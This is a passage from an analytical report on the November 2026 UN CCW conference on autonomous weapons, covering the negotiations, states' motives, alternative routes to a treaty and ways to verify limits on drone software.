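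There is less evidence on Ukraine. Ukraine did not speak in the September discussion, and the Guardian's report lists it among the many countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. "Willing to accept" could mean that Ukraine wanted limits on the drones that Russia sends against its cities, or only that it did not want to side with Russia in front of its own supporters.

### Russia's objections to the agenda

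Russia's first move at the conference was a procedural proposal to restrict observers. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted to confine all observers, including the Red Cross and campaign groups, to one slot at the end of the day. They would have to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and a complaint from any state would end the slot. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, Britain, Germany and Panama also objected.

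Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. The other states could not outvote Russia.

Russia was probably angry with the EU when it made its demands about observers, and it also gained from the delay. It had made the same demands the previous week at two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, where nobody was proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the demands were probably not just an excuse to avoid discussing one. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia went on to filibuster and was not acting in good faith, while American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

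Another row broke out on the last day over the exclusion of countries that are not CCW parties from the negotiations, and the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Egypt supports a ban but is not a CCW party.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. A slower proposal, with a 2028 deadline, had wider support. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, though Jurist notes that this includes some that were only open to negotiating one.

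Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States proposed taking five years and favoured voluntary norms. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed the five-year plan, saying that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008, but the major military powers were absent from those negotiations and so could not slow them down.

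China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, according to the Guardian. Its public statement in September had been more careful. Its delegate hoped for "consensus-based negotiations" on the expert group's next mandate, not on a treaty.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account concerns closed meetings, but it is consistent with the final result and with the wording of a draft that Reuters saw on Friday. The table shows the main changes.

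| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
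| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Accepting a mixture of binding and non-binding rules was one of the smaller concessions, since Switzerland and Norway had already said in September that they would do so. The majority gave up much more when it dropped the presumption of a protocol, because that left open whether there would be a treaty at all. Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty.

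By 2:00 on Saturday the proposal no longer promised a treaty, yet Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. It is hard to tell whether an ambassador who says he cannot agree is telling the truth, and he gets concessions either way. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but these last changes seem to have been made mainly for Russia.

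The conference ended shortly before 5:00 on 21 November. Its decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Was it a step forward?

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

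The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found the result disappointing.

The new wording leaves more room for a treaty than some critics suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. Russia sponsored that resolution, so it can hardly think that the word rules one out. A mandate that leaves the form open can also lead to a binding agreement. In December 2002 the CCW parties told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it would be binding, and less than a year later they adopted a protocol. However,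 the major powers were willing to accept that protocol, while in 2026 several of them did not want one on autonomous weapons.

A stronger mandate would not have removed the veto. Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate" and a deadline, it could have blocked the finished protocol in 2028. The majority mainly lost the presumption that the talks would produce a treaty, which would have made a later refusal more embarrassing. Russia tolerated considerable embarrassment that week, so this might not have constrained it much. The presumption could have mattered more to the United States, whose delegates apparently preferred not to stand alone.

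The new mandate is a small improvement on the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the group could write only "elements" of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. But it will start from the September text, and the states that removed predictability and traceability from that text can keep them out in the same way.

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the week of the conference. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human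 control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The US government said the leaders had specifically discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it still would not accept a binding treaty in Geneva.

If Bessent's version is accurate, the two presidents agreed in principle to something many treaty supporters want. But "involved" is as vague as it was in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and could cover launching a drone that finds its own target. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 statement covers far more weapons, so it would be much harder to keep and verify.

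Both leaders may sincerely fear an accidental war between fleets of drones. However, an unwritten understanding doesn't require either of them to change a programme or let in inspectors, so it is poor evidence that this fear outweighs their wish to win the technological race.

### Applying the five tests

The tests of a state's motive for proposing a limit were what the limit would cover, whether it would bind that state, what the state is building, what its officials say in private, and whether its position changes with its capability.

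Russia proposed no limit and helped remove several from the September text. The war has given it far more experience with drones than it had in 2018, but its position has not changed. None of the six motives for supporting limits seems to apply to Russia. It is harder to say why Russia objected to a mere word after it had already secured a text that promised no treaty. Moscow may have given its delegation rigid orders, or it may have wanted to show that nothing happens in Geneva without its consent.

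The United States is in a similar position but behaved differently. The cuts to the September text, particularly the removal of references to development, would protect its programmes. A five-year process would also suit the United States if it expects to be further ahead by then. But it looked for a compromise, which it would not have needed to do if it wanted only delay, because Russia was already delaying the talks. Perhaps American diplomats wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where they have a veto, and feared that a complete failure would drive other states to negotiate elsewhere.

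China's reported willingness to accept a protocol probably carried little risk, because China could expect Russia to block a treaty and could take credit for being open to one. No one had settled what the protocol would prohibit, either. China joined the consensus on the September description, which covers far more weapons than its own five criteria, but the description by itself bans nothing. A firm commitment would be striking, because China's armed forces have become much stronger since 2018 and its fear of being overtaken should have faded. Its motive will be easier to judge when it has to accept or reject a rule against weapons that the September description covers but its own criteria do not.

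The rules France now wants to negotiate would bind it and could affect its arms industry. In April 2018 it rejected any new law, but in October 2026 it called for a draft protocol. Over those years both its technology and Russia's improved, and American AI companies moved well ahead of European ones. France might want limits because the war made the danger to civilians more obvious, or because it now expects others to outbuild it. Its proposals do not show which explanation is right. In September its delegate praised the "clear prohibitions" in a text, though Brazil considered them diluted, so France may be content with a treaty that would restrict it very little. Much of this applies to Germany too.

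A humanitarian motive fits the seven countries behind the one-year proposal best. None of them is racing anyone to build autonomous weapons. Four of them had helped Norway get cluster munitions banned, and Belgium banned those weapons in its own law in 2006, before there was a treaty. Austria and Belgium destroyed their stocks of cluster munitions. These governments have accepted bans on weapons they owned, unlike Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba, which wanted to restrict autonomous weapons but kept their landmines. However, Panama has no army and Ireland has no enemy on its border, so these countries gave up less than a country under threat would have.

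Some observers also had mixed motives. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation, told the September meeting that it wanted a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately understand. It also asked for a transfer of AI technology to developing countries so that richer ones would not have a monopoly.

Ukraine would be the most informative case, because it would be restricting weapons it may need to survive. A detailed Ukrainian proposal that limited its own drones as well as Russia's would be hard to explain as a gesture. Willingness to accept an unwritten protocol that Russia was certain to oppose is much weaker evidence. There is almost no evidence on the fourth test for any of these governments. The closest thing to a private record of the conference is what diplomats told reporters about one another, and most of them had a reason to blame Russia.

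## Ways to a binding agreement after November 2026

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, but any CCW party can block that instrument from becoming a treaty. Supporters of binding rules could instead call a negotiating conference by majority vote, negotiate through the General Assembly, or negotiate on their own. The leading military powers could also make a narrower deal among themselves.

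| Route | Who can block it | Motives it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol by consensus | Any CCW party | The wish to preserve a lead, and fear of being overtaken if rivals join |
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | 64 of the 128 parties, by not agreeing to hold it, and perhaps any state once it meets | Humanitarian, and fear of being overtaken if rivals join |
| General Assembly or separate conference | More than a third of the states voting, under the usual rules | Humanitarian and pacifist |
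| Deal among the leading powers | Any power whose participation the others consider essential | Fear of the race itself, fear of being overtaken, and the wish to preserve a lead |

### A CCW protocol by consensus

The current mandate can produce a protocol only if the expert group agrees on a text and recommends making it binding, and the CCW parties then adopt it. One objection at any step is enough to stop it. An adopted protocol would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it, under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), the CCW's full text. It would bind only the states that chose to join. Russia could therefore insist on weakening a protocol and then stay out of it.

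The CCW offers some reassurance to states that fear a rival. Parties to a protocol must obey it when they fight each other, even if an outsider joins the war. But unless the protocol goes further, they need not obey it against an enemy that has neither joined nor agreed to apply it. Poland could accept limits on autonomous weapons and still ignore them in a war with Russia if Russia did neither, although the general law of war would still apply. Humanitarian supporters have good reason to dislike this rule, because it removes protection in some of the wars where people are most likely to need it.

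### A conference called by 65 states

Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol to the UN secretary-general, who then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agree, he must convene one promptly and invite every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) puts that majority at 65 parties and suggests this route if the November conference cannot agree on a mandate to negotiate. Egypt, which is not a CCW party, could take full part in the conference but would have no say in whether to hold it.

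By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, five more than Article 8 requires, but they had not agreed to call a conference over Russian and American objections. Many of them supported a 42-state statement that, as quoted by Automated Decision Research, referred to negotiations "within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text". An Article 8 conference would formally be within the CCW, but some governments probably had in mind a mandate that everyone could accept. If six of the 70 did not agree to a conference, supporters would need other parties to reach the required number.

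One state might also be able to block the result. The conference can agree on protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". Since states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, Russia could argue that a protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that the phrase only requires adoption at an international conference, which can choose its own voting rules. The first argument at such a conference would therefore probably be about procedure. Opponents of a treaty could attend and prolong that argument, because the secretary-general has to invite them too.

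### The General Assembly or a separate conference

States could avoid the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes two ways to do so. One is through the General Assembly, where 123 states voted in 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the text in July 2017 after four weeks of formal sessions. The Netherlands voted against the treaty, which would have blocked it under a consensus rule. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in the negotiations.

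A separate conference lets its organisers decide who can negotiate. In the final talks on landmines and cluster munitions, only states that had endorsed a declaration supporting a treaty could participate fully, while others could observe. Both conferences allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, though neither needed a vote. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote encouraged delegations to compromise.

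Several experienced states could lead such a process. Of the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation in 2026, all but Panama had belonged to the leading group for at least one of these three treaties, and Austria, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to all three. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes an interview in which Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, warned of a breakaway treaty. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

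Fewer states support this route than the 163 that voted for the General Assembly's October resolution. A state can vote for such a resolution and still insist on the CCW, as India did in 2025. Human Rights Watch replies that the Geneva talks could continue alongside a separate treaty, and that in 2019 states described the CCW only as *an* appropriate framework, which allows for others.

### A deal among the leading powers

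A deal between the United States and China, perhaps with Russia, would have no fixed procedure. A treaty would be slower and would normally need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A political understanding, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen, would be quick but not binding.

States could probably agree most easily on preventing the accidental war that Altmann and Sauer worry about. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Neither side needed inspectors, because each could see what the other's ships were doing. A similar agreement could keep uncrewed ships and aircraft a minimum distance from the other side's forces, whatever software they ran. This would suit governments that fear the race itself, but it would not protect civilians in Sudan or Ukraine.

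Limits on the number or type of weapons would do more to reassure a government that fears being overtaken, but that government would also have to consider countries outside the deal. When the United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating, and American officials also complained that China was free to build the banned missiles. A deal on autonomous weapons between Washington and Beijing would raise similar questions about Russia and India, and India's participation would depend partly on Pakistan's.

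The powers would also have to believe each other's promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a country may be willing to keep a promise today but very tempted to break it once it is far ahead. Another is that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. Both difficulties apply to autonomous weapons, and American votes at the UN have already switched after a change of president. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate to a rival that is uncertain about American intentions than to one already convinced they are hostile.

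### Is a treaty without the great powers worth having?

Someone who wants machines to kill fewer people gains something from every country that joins a treaty, and can hope that stigma will influence the rest. A government that fears a rival gains very little unless the rival joins and somebody can check that it complies. In the earlier invented example, signing a treaty that the rival has not joined is worth −10, the same as signing one on which the rival is certain to cheat. The laggard, which has a 30 per cent chance of winning, values the race at −7 and refuses to sign. It would sign only if humanitarian concern lowered the value it puts on racing by more than 3. Austria is not in such a race and can sign without giving up much.

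The record of earlier treaties gives supporters some encouragement. According to Human Rights Watch, by 2022 the landmine treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines, and parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. There were no reports of any party using cluster munitions after the treaty's adoption. Some of these countries did have weapons to give up, and more than half of the states with stockpiles had taken part in the negotiations. The stigma also affected at least one American company, Textron, the last US manufacturer of cluster bombs, which stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and political obstacles to exporting them.

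But the stigma weakened when the weapons were most useful. Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, both used them after the 2022 invasion. In 2023 the United States began sending its own to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells. The nuclear ban is a more discouraging precedent because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Stigma may also work less well on autonomous weapons because it is hard to tell when someone has used one. Creutz (2026), in a Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper on regulating these weapons, gives the example of a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. States and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether such cases involved full autonomy. An army accused of using an autonomous drone can say that a pilot chose the target, whereas anyone who finds a landmine knows what it is.

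Creutz also warns that leaving the CCW could duplicate work and alienate the most technologically advanced states. This objection became weaker in November 2026, since staying in the CCW had not persuaded Russia or the United States either. It is still a serious concern with France and Germany, which want a protocol but might not join a breakaway conference. Their absence would do more harm than Russia's, because they might realistically accept limits on weapons they could build.

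Some diplomats prefer smaller steps. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides this option, and that political declarations or guidance on existing law can influence armies and prepare the way for a treaty. Others fear that a modest agreement would make a stronger one harder to get. Creutz expects non-binding rules to make more progress with the great powers, but notes that Russia opposes those too.

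A treaty without the great powers would probably do some good, mainly by restricting what its members buy, export and use. It would do much more good if it bound the states Stop Killer Robots describes as having a declared military interest in autonomous weapons than if it bound only countries that never planned to have them.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

States can abandon humanitarian commitments when a dangerous neighbour has not made them, as five did with the landmine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their troops needed more freedom to choose how to defend those countries. Finland announced in April that it would also leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in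 January 2026 and Poland's in February.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, signed a decree on withdrawal from the mine ban treaty in June 2025, on the grounds that Russia had never joined it and was using mines against Ukraine. But under the treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

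Norway was the only one of the six European NATO members with a land border with Russia to stay in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for fighters elsewhere in the world to use them again. Norway's decision is good evidence of a humanitarian motive, though staying was less risky for Norway than it would have been for Finland. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Most of the roughly 160 other parties also stayed, but few of them expect an invasion, so their decision is much weaker evidence of how they would behave under threat.

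The five governments may have cared about mine victims even though they withdrew. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines to comply with the treaty, and all five promised to keep obeying humanitarian law. But the withdrawals suggest that even an expensive commitment does not reliably predict what a country will do once it fears for its survival, particularly if its enemy is free to use the weapon.

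The same countries are already cautious about autonomous weapons. According to Creutz, the Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained on UN resolutions about them, probably to keep their options open against Russia, and Estonia opposes a treaty. Finland is more favourable and supports the two-tier approach. In September 2025, five months after announcing that it would leave the landmine treaty, it joined the other Nordic countries in the 42-state call for negotiations. It may have seen no contradiction, because the landmine treaty bans a whole type of weapon, while a two-tier treaty could still allow most of the drones Finland wants.

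The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much harder for these countries to accept. A drone that patrols a border and attacks soldiers who cross it serves much the same purpose as a minefield. The CCW's exception for enemies that have not joined a protocol might make such a ban tolerable to them. The landmine treaty has no such exception, since its parties promised never to use mines "under any circumstances".

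### Checking a software setting

Suppose a treaty allows drones to strike a target selected by a pilot but forbids them to select people by themselves. Inspectors visit a depot and find a thousand drones running permitted software. After they leave, a technician installs a forbidden version from a laptop. The drones' shape, range and explosive charge stay the same, so neither a satellite nor a sensor at the factory gate can detect the change.

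Letting inspectors read the software would not solve the problem. It would show a possible enemy how to jam or fool the owner's drones, which is the kind of danger that Coe and Vaynman think prevents many arms control deals. Modern image-recognition software also learns from examples, so inspectors could read every line of code and still not know what a drone would attack. Video of a strike would not help much either, because it would look the same whether a pilot or the software had chosen the target.

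In 2013 Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, suggested checking records of attacks instead. An army would store the video and the operator's commands for each attack, and calculate a short code, or digital fingerprint, from the file. It would give only the fingerprint to an international body, so the file itself would stay secret unless someone questioned the attack. The army would then have to produce the file, which would no longer match the fingerprint if anyone had altered even one frame.

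This would make it difficult to invent an operator afterwards. But an army could fail to record some attacks, or fake a record before calculating its fingerprint. A genuine record might also show only that an officer clicked "approve" a second after the software suggested a target. The system would work better for a government that wants to show it is complying than against one determined to cheat.

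Limits on hardware would be easier to check. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it difficult or impossible for a country to do what it has promised not to do. One example would be building drones without processors powerful enough to recognise people, which inspectors could check by opening a few drones. But such a processor also lets a drone keep following a vehicle after the enemy jams its radio link, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up that ability.

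### What partial limits could achieve

Several proposed limits would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to prove what the software can do.

| Measure | What outsiders could check | Motives it would serve best |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking only objects that are military by nature | Who and what the weapons hit | Humanitarian, including concern for dignity |
| Keeping out of certain places | Where the attacks happen | Humanitarian for towns, and fear of the race itself for areas near rival fleets or nuclear forces |
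| A short time limit on searching | The longest possible flight, from the batteries or fuel tanks of captured drones | Humanitarian |
| A record of each attack | Whether the file matches its fingerprint | Humanitarian, and fear of the race itself if states share records after an accident |
| Declared tests | What the weapon does in front of observers | Fear of the race itself, and the commercial interest of reliable suppliers |

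A simple time limit can greatly reduce the area a weapon searches. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour and scanning a strip 500 metres wide covers 30 square kilometres in an hour, but only 5 in ten minutes. A commander can know far more about who is in the smaller area, and those people have less time to move. Battery life is only a rough check on compliance, since a drone that can fly for an hour may still obey a ten-minute limit on searching.

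Limits on targets are easier to enforce through publicity than limits on autonomy. If autonomous drones may attack only tanks, warships and similar objects, deaths far from any such object are evidence that something went wrong. An army could still claim that a human pilot had chosen to attack those people, but records would help to settle the question. Target limits and records together would largely satisfy supporters who object to machines choosing human targets, though machines could still choose to attack tanks with crews inside.

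Declared tests would help prevent accidents. States could announce a trial in advance and let observers check whether the weapon stops on its operator's command and whether it mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile. A company like Anthropic might also welcome an agreed standard of reliability. But observers would learn nothing about weapons that a state did not declare, and software that passed a test might be changed afterwards. The tests could also worry a rival by showing how good the weapons are.

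These measures would do little for a government that fears being overtaken, because a rival could comply with all of them and still win with a swarm that destroys every tank in sight within ten minutes. That government needs limits on the number of weapons. The powers can count large uncrewed aircraft and warships fairly well by satellite, so they could agree on a ceiling for these without deciding how autonomous each one is. They could not count small drones this way.

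Better checking would also persuade some rivals to join before others. In the invented example, two equal rivals would accept a treaty only if q, the chance of undetected cheating, were below 0.3, so reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 would persuade them. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning would still refuse until q fell below 0.1. Humanitarian supporters do not have to wait for better checking. The landmine treaty relies mostly on governments' own reports and on monitoring by campaigners, and a treaty on autonomous targets could begin the same way while the powers argued separately about fleets and inspections.
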